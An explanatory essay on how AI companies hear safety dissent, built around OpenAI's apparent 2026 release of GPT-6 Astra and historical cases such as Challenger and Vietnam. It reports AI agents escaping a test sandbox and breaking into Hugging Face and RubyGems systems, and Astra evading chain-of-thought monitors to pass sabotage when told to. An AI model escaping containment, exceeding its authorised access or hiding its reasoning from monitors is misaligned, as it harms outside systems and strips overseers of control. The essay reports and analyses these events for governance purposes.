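# How AI companies hear safety dissent from staff and outside critics

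## What counts as safety dissent, and who decides

A few companies build the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough. The largest publish a *safety framework*. These rules cover how to test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and what safeguards it then needs. Applying the rules takes judgement, and the people who know the evidence best sometimes disagree about it. *Safety dissent* is a reasoned statement, by someone with relevant knowledge, that a safety decision or the judgement behind it is wrong. The dissenter may be an employee who ran the tests or a university scientist who has only read the published results.

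A company faces release decisions well before it sells anything. It decides whether to continue training a model and whether to let its own staff and systems use it, and only then whether to offer it to the public. The term *release decision* covers all three choices because a model can do harm at any of these stages.

In July 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment where OpenAI was testing them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) describes other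 cases that came out in September. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported a fourth incident in which one of its models had got into a real outside system during a security test, this time in January, and researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public store of software packages, in May. By then the large companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping work, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed slowing frontier development. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed, that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the worry a distraction, and that six companies then promised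 the White House to police themselves.

### One release, from the tests to the board

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, seven weeks after Hugging Face's notice. Astra was not involved in the intrusion, but the public record of the decision to release it is detailed enough to follow.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. For hacking, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal. Experts test the model, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and executives accept or reject the recommendation. A safety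 committee of the board oversees the executives.

People can object to how a safety test is set up before it produces a result. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks a model to predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, and lower scores mean better predictions. After internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, OpenAI set the threshold for concern at 9.40. GPT-6 Astra scored 13.13, so it did not reach the threshold. OpenAI acknowledges in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, that such a threshold is hard to set. Anyone who thought 9.40 was too lenient had the most influence before the score came in, because a later proposal to move the threshold looks like an attempt to change the result.

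Test results also need interpreting. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI distrusted the score. In one task, Astra had failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw from memory and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed too recently for Astra to have learned them.

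On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet its new security controls. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra met that level. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break through a widely used browser's defences after 29 hours. They found that the copy under attack lacked some of the normal protections, but Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges set by Irregular, an outside security lab, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Experts could fairly disagree about whether these results amounted to "many"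 hardened systems. OpenAI took the cautious reading, so a dissenter at this stage might well have been someone who thought the label premature.

The safeguards are harder to judge, because they need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company decides what is sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for hacking help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test with decoy targets, Astra never went for the decoys, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, had done so in 56% of trials. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble, had become less revealing. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes got sabotage past them. Someone could accept all of these results and still think the model unfit for release. Internal objections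 probably have the most influence on whether the safeguards are judged sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections, so it can turn a doubt into a condition on the release.

OpenAI was changing the process in those weeks. It dissolved the Preparedness team, which had watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written news summary. It was also rewriting the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

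Executives hear an objection only if it accompanies the recommendation they receive. At OpenAI, the last internal body to hear an objection is a board committee, which The Star's *Who is Zico Kolter?* (2025) described as a four-person panel with authority to halt a release. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the committee after Astra's release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide, and the board then receives their decision along with the internal feedback. The board must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that rival companies create anyway. A board that hears about a disagreement after the decision can learn from it but is less likely to act on it.

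Outsiders have a marginal role. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the US government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes. That review is voluntary, and the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) noted. Public critics had even less time. On the day of the release, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that safety experts were alarmed by a method in Astra's design that might bring forward the point at which people can no longer follow an agent's reasoning. Criticism at that stage can still affect the next model, or what the company says publicly about the current one. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Later that month it held back the successor, GPT-6.1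 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. It is not publicly known whether critics influenced either decision.

It is also not public whether anyone inside the company objected to releasing Astra. *Path to Astra* gives the conclusion as something "we believe". Neither that document nor the safety overview contains a dissenting view or a statement that there was none, so readers cannot tell whether the judgement was unanimous.

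### Four kinds of objection

Suppose an engineer thinks that monitors are too weak a safeguard because a model can sometimes evade them. Nobody has broken a rule or hidden anything, but the engineer disagrees with a judgement. A useful channel for this disagreement puts the argument before people who know the evidence and can still change the decision, and gives the engineer a reasoned answer. Most safety dissent is probably of this kind, and the share may be growing. Anthropic (2026) said in February that ruling out one of its capability thresholds had come to need assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR, an outside evaluator, observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's verdict on its model's research ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which the company could weigh wrongly without breaching any policy.

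Now suppose the engineer reports that a team restarted a training run without the controls the company had promised. This is a *report of a broken rule*. Someone can establish from records whether it is true. It may accuse a named colleague, and it needs an investigator who does not work for that colleague and, often, anonymity. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* separate the two, listing a forum for general concerns, an anonymous channel for suspected violations of its safety policy, and an emergency line.

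A *disclosure to an authority* goes to a regulator, the police or a court, which can demand documents and impose penalties. Hugging Face made one when it reported the July intrusion to law enforcement. An employee who does the same takes a risk that a company does not, because the evidence usually belongs to the employer. Such disclosures are therefore of little use to employees without legal protection.

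*Public criticism* needs no permission and reaches everyone, including rivals and attackers. But the critic either lacks the confidential evidence or cannot lawfully show it, and nobody has to reply.

Mixing these up means that both disagreements and violations get mishandled. A compliance office that receives the engineer's doubt about monitoring will look for a violation, find none and close the file, and the company may conclude that it has no dissent. A manager who treats a report of a skipped safety control as a difference of opinion will weigh it when someone should be checking the logs. The word *whistleblowing*, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger through a protected channel, fits the broken rule and the disclosure to an authority, but it fits plain disagreement poorly because a person who thinks a 91.5% refusal rate is too low isn't accusing anyone.

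### Voice and exit

An employee whose objection fails can keep pressing for change or leave. In a 1970 book about organisations in decline, the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses *voice* and *exit*. The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers have reason to listen to someone who could leave. But easy exit also weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first.

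In February 2026, the radio station KFGO relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, and most of her former colleagues probably cannot either, but they may well consider her firing when deciding whether to raise objections of their own.

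David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, after more than three years working on safety transparency there, and published an essay calling its safety culture broken. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought he should have stayed to fight for a change in the company's thinking, but found that next to impossible at the speed things were moving. His departure turned an internal objection into public criticism, but OpenAI lost a critic with access to the evidence, which he can no longer see.

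### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

That loss of access matters because so much of the evidence is private. Many people can correct a wrong judgement based on public data, so it matters little if one of them keeps quiet. Silence does more harm when only a few hundred employees and a handful of admitted reviewers can see the data, because fewer people are left to catch the mistake.

In July, for example, Hugging Face had the full log of the attack, with more than 17,000 recorded events, and used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It still could not tell whose agent had carried out the attack, though OpenAI could. Rai reports Joe Benton's more general point that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in the late summer.

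A company can also answer any outside critic by saying that the critic lacks the facts, and often this is true. *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (Semafor, 2026) reports that after Astra's release, safety experts wanted to know how the model did so much while thinking so little "out loud". As outsiders, they could only ask. A company can't give the same answer to an employee who has read the same test results as the executives. Even a brief public record of inside disagreement would help outsiders. For example, a company could disclose that three of nine reviewers opposed a release and summarize their reasons, which would help the public judge how far to trust the decision without revealing trade secrets.

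There are still fair reasons to limit dissent. One is secrecy. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had broken into because some might still be unpatched, and a dissenter who published them would be helping attackers. Another is speed, which can also serve safety. OpenAI reached its August verdict overnight and paused work at once, and a rule requiring weeks of consultation would have delayed the pause. Delay can itself reduce safety. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That argument is worth considering, but any company could make it for any release, so it needs evidence each time.

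A dissenter can reasonably claim a hearing and an answer, but not control over the outcome. Experts can disagree about Astra's monitors indefinitely, so somebody has to decide. If any single objection could block a release, the most worried person would make the decision, and executives would have a motive to exclude worried people. Secrecy is a reason to keep evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from colleagues who already have clearance. Haste may excuse a short deadline for objections, but it doesn't excuse never going back to them.

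### Questions to put to any dissent process

- Whom does the company ask, and when? It matters whether they include people outside the team that built the model, whether they see the full evidence, and whether the date of the release is still open when they see it.
- Who has to answer? An objection that goes to a forum may get sympathy and nothing else. A process has some force if a named person with power over the decision must reply to the substance, in writing, by a set time.
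- What goes on record? Look for the objection itself, in the dissenter's words, along with the reply, and for whether the board and any outside reviewer receive both. A record also lets people check later who was right.
- What happens to the dissenter? Written promises against retaliation are a start. It tells more to find out where the people who objected to the last few decisions are now, and whether they still get to see the evidence.

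## How critics were shut out of security and policy decisions

AI companies have published very little about how they treated people who objected to particular releases. Governments have published more, because a disaster usually brings an inquiry and archivists eventually open the files. Five American decisions are especially well documented: the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the escalation of the Vietnam War in 1965, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, and the handling of damage to the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Each time, someone with relevant knowledge objected beforehand and the objection failed, for reasons that varied more than people usually assume.

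### The groupthink model

One explanation for why criticism goes unheard is *groupthink*, in which a close group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of alternatives. In *Groupthink* (1971), the psychologist Irving Janis asked how advisers as able as President Kennedy's could have approved the Bay of Pigs plan. He concluded that members of a friendly, loyal group come to believe in whatever the group seems to favour, because disagreement would spoil a unity they value. They go easy on the plan even in their own thinking, without anyone threatening them, so an investigator who looks for bullying may find only polite discussion.

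*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a research review, lists the seven conditions that Janis later settled on as making groupthink likely. The group is cohesive and cut off from outside opinion. Its leader promotes a favoured solution, and the group has no methodical procedure for weighing options. Its members think alike, face a stressful outside threat, and have low confidence, perhaps after a recent failure.

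Janis described eight symptoms of groupthink. Four concern the group's view of the world: members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. The other four directly affect dissent. Members put pressure on anyone who expresses doubt, censor themselves and take silence for agreement, and some appoint themselves "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader and the rest of the group.

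Janis's model predicts defects in decision-making that someone could check against meeting minutes. The group discusses only a few options, often two. It doesn't re-examine its preferred option when new risks emerge, or ask whether a rejected one could be made cheaper or safer. It makes little use of experts in its own organisation, favours facts that support its plan, and prepares no backup plan. Janis expected these defects to make bad outcomes more likely, but not certain.

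### The Bay of Pigs

In early 1961 the CIA planned to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Kennedy wanted the operation to look like an internal uprising. Objections reached senior officials by several routes. Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued for delay at a White House meeting on 18 February, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. At the end of March his deputy warned him in a memorandum against going ahead "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop" (Bowles, *A U.S. Diplomat Expresses Misgivings About the Bay of Pigs Invasion*). Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, spoke against the plan in front of Kennedy on 4 April. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, sent Kennedy a written objection the next day.

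Janis described how President Kennedy's circle shut out doubts about the Bay of Pigs invasion. Rusk did not tell the group that Bowles and two other officials strongly objected. Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt as soon as someone raised it, and he never asked whether anyone else shared it. When Fulbright finished speaking, Kennedy moved to another item. When he later polled his advisers, he skipped Schlesinger, the one man there whose misgivings he knew. Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him to stop pushing because the President had made up his mind. Schlesinger later reproached himself for saying so little in the cabinet room.

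*Cuba, 1961–1962*, the State Department's published record, complicates the story. Rusk, whom Janis cast as a mindguard, also spoke against the plan in front of Kennedy at the 4 April meeting. Schlesinger's memorandum opens with an apology for not having given Kennedy "a properly ordered answer" when the President asked for his opinion after that meeting. Kennedy had asked him in private, so nobody else could hear the answer or add to it. Schlesinger's objection was mild. He thought the risks of the operation slightly outweighed the risks of abandoning it, and he said the arguments for going ahead weighed heavily with him. In his earlier *Memorandum* to Kennedy, he listed ways to limit the diplomatic damage, including luring Castro into attacking somebody first, but did not ask for the operation to be cancelled.

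Schlesinger and a colleague had also rewritten the 36-page pamphlet that set out the public case against Castro. The State Department released it on 3 April, two days before Schlesinger advised Kennedy against the landing. Thomas Mann had told Rusk in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs* that if the United States had to use force, it should do so openly, but on 4 April he gave general approval to a plan designed to hide the US role.

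The exiles landed on 17 April and surrendered two days later. The Cuba Study Group (1961), which Kennedy set up under General Maxwell Taylor, gave a shortage of ammunition as the immediate cause of the defeat. In a companion memorandum, it found that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had preferred an earlier version of the plan, but that by going along with the final one they had given others the impression that they approved it. The CIA's *Inspector General's Survey of Cuban Operation* drew on interviews with about 125 of the agency's employees but passed no judgement on any official outside the agency, so it could not examine why the President's advisers had kept their doubts to themselves.

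### Vietnam

George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, is the best-known dissenter of the Vietnam War. White (2007), in *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s*, shows that he was more hesitant than his reputation suggests. In November 1961 Ball told President Kennedy that sending the first combat troops would lead to 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years. Kennedy told him he was crazy, but by the end of 1966 more than 380,000 were there. After that exchange, Ball attended 25 meetings with Kennedy on Vietnam without raising the point again. In August 1963 he pressed colleagues to back a coup against South Vietnam's president, which tied the United States more closely to the governments that followed. A year later he helped draft the congressional resolution that let President Johnson wage the war as he saw fit. White argues that Ball acted this way because he did not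 want to become isolated and lose his influence.

Ball became a regular critic only when Johnson asked him to. In September 1964 he argued against a naval patrol, and Johnson found the argument persuasive and told him to act as critic of the more aggressive advisers. By 5 October Ball had written 67 pages arguing that bombing the North would fail, that ground troops would make things worse, and that the United States should negotiate. He sent copies to Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. McNamara, by Ball's account, regarded the paper as "next to treason". Ball held it back from Johnson so as not to distract him during the election campaign, and the three recipients rejected it in November. Johnson got it from an aide on 24 February 1965 and asked why he had not read it before. By then he had already confirmed his decision to bomb the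 North. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the paper includes a recollection by William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and also an official, that Johnson had commissioned it himself, which would make the delay of four and a half months even harder to excuse.

Johnson gave Ball his fullest hearing on 21 July 1965, when McNamara was proposing to raise the American force from 75,000 to about 175,000. The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* show that, before the President came in, the advisers discussed when to tell the public. One of the Bundys suggested that Rusk follow the President's speech with a "statement of total unanimity". When Johnson arrived, he asked whether anyone opposed the plan. Ball said he foresaw a perilous voyage, but that he was committed if the decision was to go ahead. Johnson pressed him for an alternative. Ball replied that he had had his day in court, and the President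 called a second session that afternoon to hear his case.

Ball said at that session that the United States could not win, and that public support would fall as casualties rose, as it had during the Korean War. He proposed making demands that the Saigon government would refuse, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. Johnson questioned him closely. Johnson doubted that Western troops could win in the jungle, but he also feared that the world would call America a paper tiger. McGeorge Bundy objected that Ball was proposing a radical switch without evidence that it was needed. Rusk and Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, sided with McNamara. A week later Johnson announced that he was sending the troops.

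James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, described the same process in *How Could Vietnam Happen* (1968) and called it "the domestication of dissenters". Dissenters wanted to stay on the team, and their colleagues wanted a clear conscience, so the group made dissenters feel at home. Ball became the in-house *devil's advocate*, a person assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe. Ball believed what he argued, but the role let his colleagues hear him from time to time, feel that they had considered the other side, and carry on. Thomson's own superior called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted to enjoying it. Johnson greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left.

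Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap". An official who objects too often loses influence, so he gives way on one issue to stay useful on the next, where he faces the same choice. As Vietnam became a more sensitive subject, senior generalists took it over and shut out the specialists, who were mostly pessimistic. Superiors considered the doubters especially good at soothing critics outside the government, because they could sympathise. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working time on public relations. As with Schlesinger's pamphlet and Ball's resolution, someone who doubted the policy was helping to write its defence.

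### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, joined a teleconference with NASA managers about the next morning's launch. The forecast was far colder than for any earlier flight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster's segments, and the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson feared that the rings would not seal in the cold. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any previous flight. One of the NASA managers responsible for the boosters said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.

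Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again. A senior executive then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to recommend the launch, and the engineers had no vote. When the line reopened, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing against the launch after the call.

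Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had originally recommended against launching or that its engineers still opposed it. It also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer.

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and film examined the next day showed that a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, and NASA staff tried three times to get them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, called off the approach to the military after she asked around and found nobody with a formal requirement for the pictures. Foam had hit shuttles many times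 before, and managers thought of the damage as something to repair after landing. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers who had asked for pictures, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but he never sent it.

The shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, and its crew of seven died. The accident board found that managers had reversed NASA's usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the flight was unsafe, rather than safe. The engineers could not do so without the pictures that managers had refused. The board concluded that NASA's culture was as responsible for the accident as the foam.

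### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the US government learned that Iraq was buying tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts concluded that they were parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be the bodies of artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and also doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

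The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint judgement for the President and Congress, included both dissents. But most agencies had sided with the CIA, so the CIA's view became the main finding and the specialists' opinion appeared as a minority position. The public version, released a few days later, said only that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, so readers could not tell that the doubters included the people who knew most about centrifuges.

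After the invasion, American inspectors in Iraq concluded that the tubes had been for rockets. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee found that the evidence had not supported the estimate's claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and criticised the public version for leaving out the dissents. The case suggests that written dissent is not enough, since the dissenters were right and had put their objections in writing but still made little difference.

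### How well groupthink explains these cases

Janis built his model from the Bay of Pigs, Vietnam and a few other episodes, so those cases cannot independently prove it. Philip Tetlock and four colleagues carried out the most careful test on historical records in 1992. They coded ten decisions, including Janis's original seven, from books and articles about them. The coders used a *Q sort*, ranking a fixed set of statements from most to least characteristic of each group. The researchers then compared each case's profile with ideal profiles of groupthink, careful decision making and other ways to go wrong.

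Esser reports that the results partly supported Janis. The profiles matched his sorting of all seven original cases into five bad decisions and two careful ones. But in a statistical model of cause and effect, the drive for agreement was strongly linked to faulty structure and procedure, and only weakly to cohesiveness or outside threat. The 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did not fit the groupthink pattern, although the mission failed and eight servicemen died.

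Esser's review covered the case studies and eleven laboratory experiments. The experimenters typically asked small groups to solve a practical problem, such as how to handle an ageing teacher who had lost control of the classroom, and varied how cohesive the group was or how its leader behaved. Cohesiveness had little consistent effect, and in some studies the closer groups censored themselves less, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Leadership mattered more. Four of the five experiments on it found that groups with a directive or power-seeking leader shared fewer facts, considered fewer solutions or showed more self-censorship, and the fifth gave mixed results. In Leana's 1985 experiment, groups tended to adopt the solution a directive leader announced early, but their members privately agreed with their group's solution less than members of other groups did.

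Clark McCauley reached a similar conclusion in 1989 when he reanalysed Janis's cases. He found that in most of them the members had come to believe in the decision, but that the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam involved *compliance*, or public agreement without private acceptance. Schlesinger and Ball clearly fit this second pattern. The difference matters in practice because asking people for their doubts only works if they still have them.

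The evidence indicates that a friendly safety team at an AI company is less worrying than Janis would suggest, and less worrying than a chief executive who names a release date before the safety discussion.

Even this evidence is thin. Most of the experiments used strangers or students with little at stake, and hardly any two used the same task. The symptoms are also hard to measure. On one commercial questionnaire, items meant to measure the same symptom had reliability scores between 0.02 and 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers also disagree about what counts as groupthink. Aldag and Fuller, who proposed a broader model in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), held that a study supports the theory only if every element appears. Esser prefers to treat groupthink as a syndrome, recognisable from most of its signs, but this makes it easier to find.

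Esser's own work on Challenger shows the difficulty. He and Joanne Lindoerfer coded 88 statements in the presidential commission's report as evidence for or against groupthink. Statements in favour were twice as common, and their share rose during the last 24 hours before launch. This is suggestive, but the commission was explaining a disaster, so its report would naturally contain more about what went wrong. Esser concluded that it was too early to judge the theory and valued it mainly for the ideas it had prompted.

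### Hearing an objection and overruling it

In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), Roderick Kramer re-examined Janis's two best-known cases using material Janis never had, including declassified documents, oral histories and participants' memoirs. He concluded that group loyalty had mattered less than Janis thought, and that Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options mainly by the political consequences, wanting above all to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. On this account, the presidents understood the objections well enough but gave other considerations more weight, so the advisers' meetings were not where the decisions went wrong.

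The Vietnam record supports much of this. At the July meeting Johnson called for objections and gave Ball an afternoon to present his. In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*, he wrote that he shared Ball's anxieties but that Ball had not offered a convincing case or a workable alternative. In the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, one official estimated what the United States was fighting for. He gave 70% of the weight to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20% to keeping territory from China and 10% to a better life for the South Vietnamese, according to the passage reproduced in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. Ball differed from the others mainly in being willing to accept a certain but limited humiliation. Better information might not have settled that disagreement, because it was about which loss was worse.

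Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts subtitled their 1979 book on the Vietnam War *The System Worked*. They meant that the government had given presidents the options and the warnings, and that presidents had knowingly chosen to do enough to avoid losing. Betts drew on that work again in *Misadventure Revisited* (1983). In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, a former Johnson aide attributed the choices of July 1965 to Johnson's passion for his domestic programme.

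I find Kramer's account more convincing for Vietnam than for the Bay of Pigs, but it leaves some things unexplained in both.

Ball's paper reached Johnson only after the bombing decision it addressed. White notes that Johnson welcomed one in-house critic but turned cold when Ball began to recruit allies, which is a way to keep dissent weak while seeming to invite it. Memoirs also tend to flatter their authors, and a president who started a disastrous war has good reason to recall that he listened carefully. Kennedy insisted on deniability in the Bay of Pigs case for plainly political reasons, but politics does not explain why Rusk kept Bowles's objection from the group.

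Better channels may help in any organisation where critics go unheard, but more channels won't change much if leaders hear the critics and decide on other grounds. In that case, the useful reform is to make the leaders state those grounds. If an AI company releases a model over an objection because a rival is about to release one, it should say so, so that its board can judge that reason.

### Normalisation of deviance

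In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains the decision mainly by the *normalisation of deviance*, rather than by group loyalty or politics. In this process, people in an organisation come to accept departures from their own standards because each departure passes without harm and becomes the baseline for the next. The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, on an early flight, engineers at Thiokol and NASA investigated, calculated a safety margin and approved further flights. When later damage was worse, they widened the range they considered acceptable. They followed the rules and documented each step.

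In Vaughan's view, Thiokol's engineers lost the argument partly because they had helped set the standard they were now asking NASA to abandon. NASA expected numbers, and theirs looked weak. Hot gas had got past the seals on a flight at 53°F, but also on one at 75°F, so cold did not seem to be the explanation. The data were much stronger than they looked, because the engineers had left out the flights without damage. The presidential commission compared all the flights and found O-ring damage on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Somebody could have made that comparison that night, and it might have won the argument.

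Vaughan explains why competent people found the launch acceptable better than she explains why the officials with the final say never learned of the objection. The commission's finding about a major customer still stands. Columbia fits her account better. Foam was not supposed to strike the shuttle, but it had done so for two decades, and by 2003 managers treated it as routine. Vaughan testified to the Columbia board, which adopted much of her analysis.

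AI companies could drift in the same way. With each new model, a company could have a sensible reason to accept a small loss of insight into the model's reasoning, like the one with GPT-6 Astra, until monitoring no longer protected anyone. A dissenter who compares each model only with the last one will never have a strong case.

### Critics who were wrong

All five cases are flawed as evidence because people chose to study them for their bad endings. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people judge an outcome to have been more likely if they know it happened than if they have the same facts without the ending, an effect called *hindsight bias*. Anyone who reads Boisjoly's warnings today knows about the explosion, and so finds it hard to see how weak the charts looked that evening.

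Disaster investigations are also a biased sample of overridden warnings. Suppose engineers raise fifty serious objections over some years, managers override forty of them, and one override leads to a disaster. The investigators will find a clear warning and a manager who ignored it. They would have found the same thing in the other thirty-nine cases, but nobody investigates a launch that went well. So these investigations cannot show how often critics are right, or how often a company should give way to them.

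Some overruled critics were probably wrong. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted air strikes, but Kennedy chose a blockade. Although he overruled these experts, Janis used the episode as a model of good decision making, and hardly anyone describes the generals as silenced. Ball was not always right either. He warned of Chinese intervention, but China never entered the ground war as it had in Korea. In 1963 he pushed for a coup despite McNamara's doubts, and it led to a series of short-lived governments.

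An organisation's handling of an objection can be judged without knowing how the decision turned out. The Iran rescue was apparently a carefully made decision that failed, and many careless decisions must have succeeded. Keeping Ball's paper from Johnson for months was a fault, whether or not the war was winnable. Organisations would provide better evidence if they recorded objections when people made them and later checked all of them, including those whose warnings did not come true. An AI company makes enough release decisions to do this.

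### Signs that critics are being excluded

- The announcement comes before the argument. Johnson's advisers discussed a statement of total unanimity before Ball had spoken.
- The leader asks for doubts in private and skips the doubter in the meeting, as Kennedy did with Schlesinger.
- Objections stop one level below the person who decides. Rusk did not pass on Bowles's, and NASA's final decision makers never heard of the Thiokol engineers'.
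- Critics have to prove danger and cannot get the evidence they need to do it. Columbia's engineers had to show that the wing was damaged without pictures of it.
- The dissenter has a nickname and a regular slot, and the policy doesn't change. Moyers was "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" while the bombing went on.
- Doubters spend their time defending the policy to outsiders, as Thomson's colleague did for three-quarters of his working day.
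- Public versions drop the names or expertise of those who disagreed, as with the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists.

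## Asking for disagreement before the decision

George Ball, the Thiokol engineers and the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists all voiced their objections. Many people who could object keep quiet, so a company that wants to hear safety dissent has to ask for it while the decision is still open. Some ways of asking work much better than others.

### Why people with something to say stay quiet

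Sometimes people are afraid to disagree, with good reason. In the months before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli sentries on the Gaza border reported what looked like preparations for an assault. A senior commander threatened to court-martial one of them if she kept talking about "nonsense", according to Hanauer and Connell's 2024 study for an American defence research institute, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*.

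Most silence at work is less dramatic. The management researchers James Detert and Amy Edmondson began with interviews at a large corporation, where people held back even suggestions that would have helped the company, and went on to surveys. In all they ran four studies, which Detert and Edmondson (2011) published as *Implicit Voice Theories*. They found five beliefs that people take for granted about speaking up:

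- The boss identifies with the way things are done and will take criticism personally.
- You need solid data or a ready solution before you say anything.
- You don't go over your boss's head.
- You don't embarrass the boss in front of other people.
- Speaking up damages your career.

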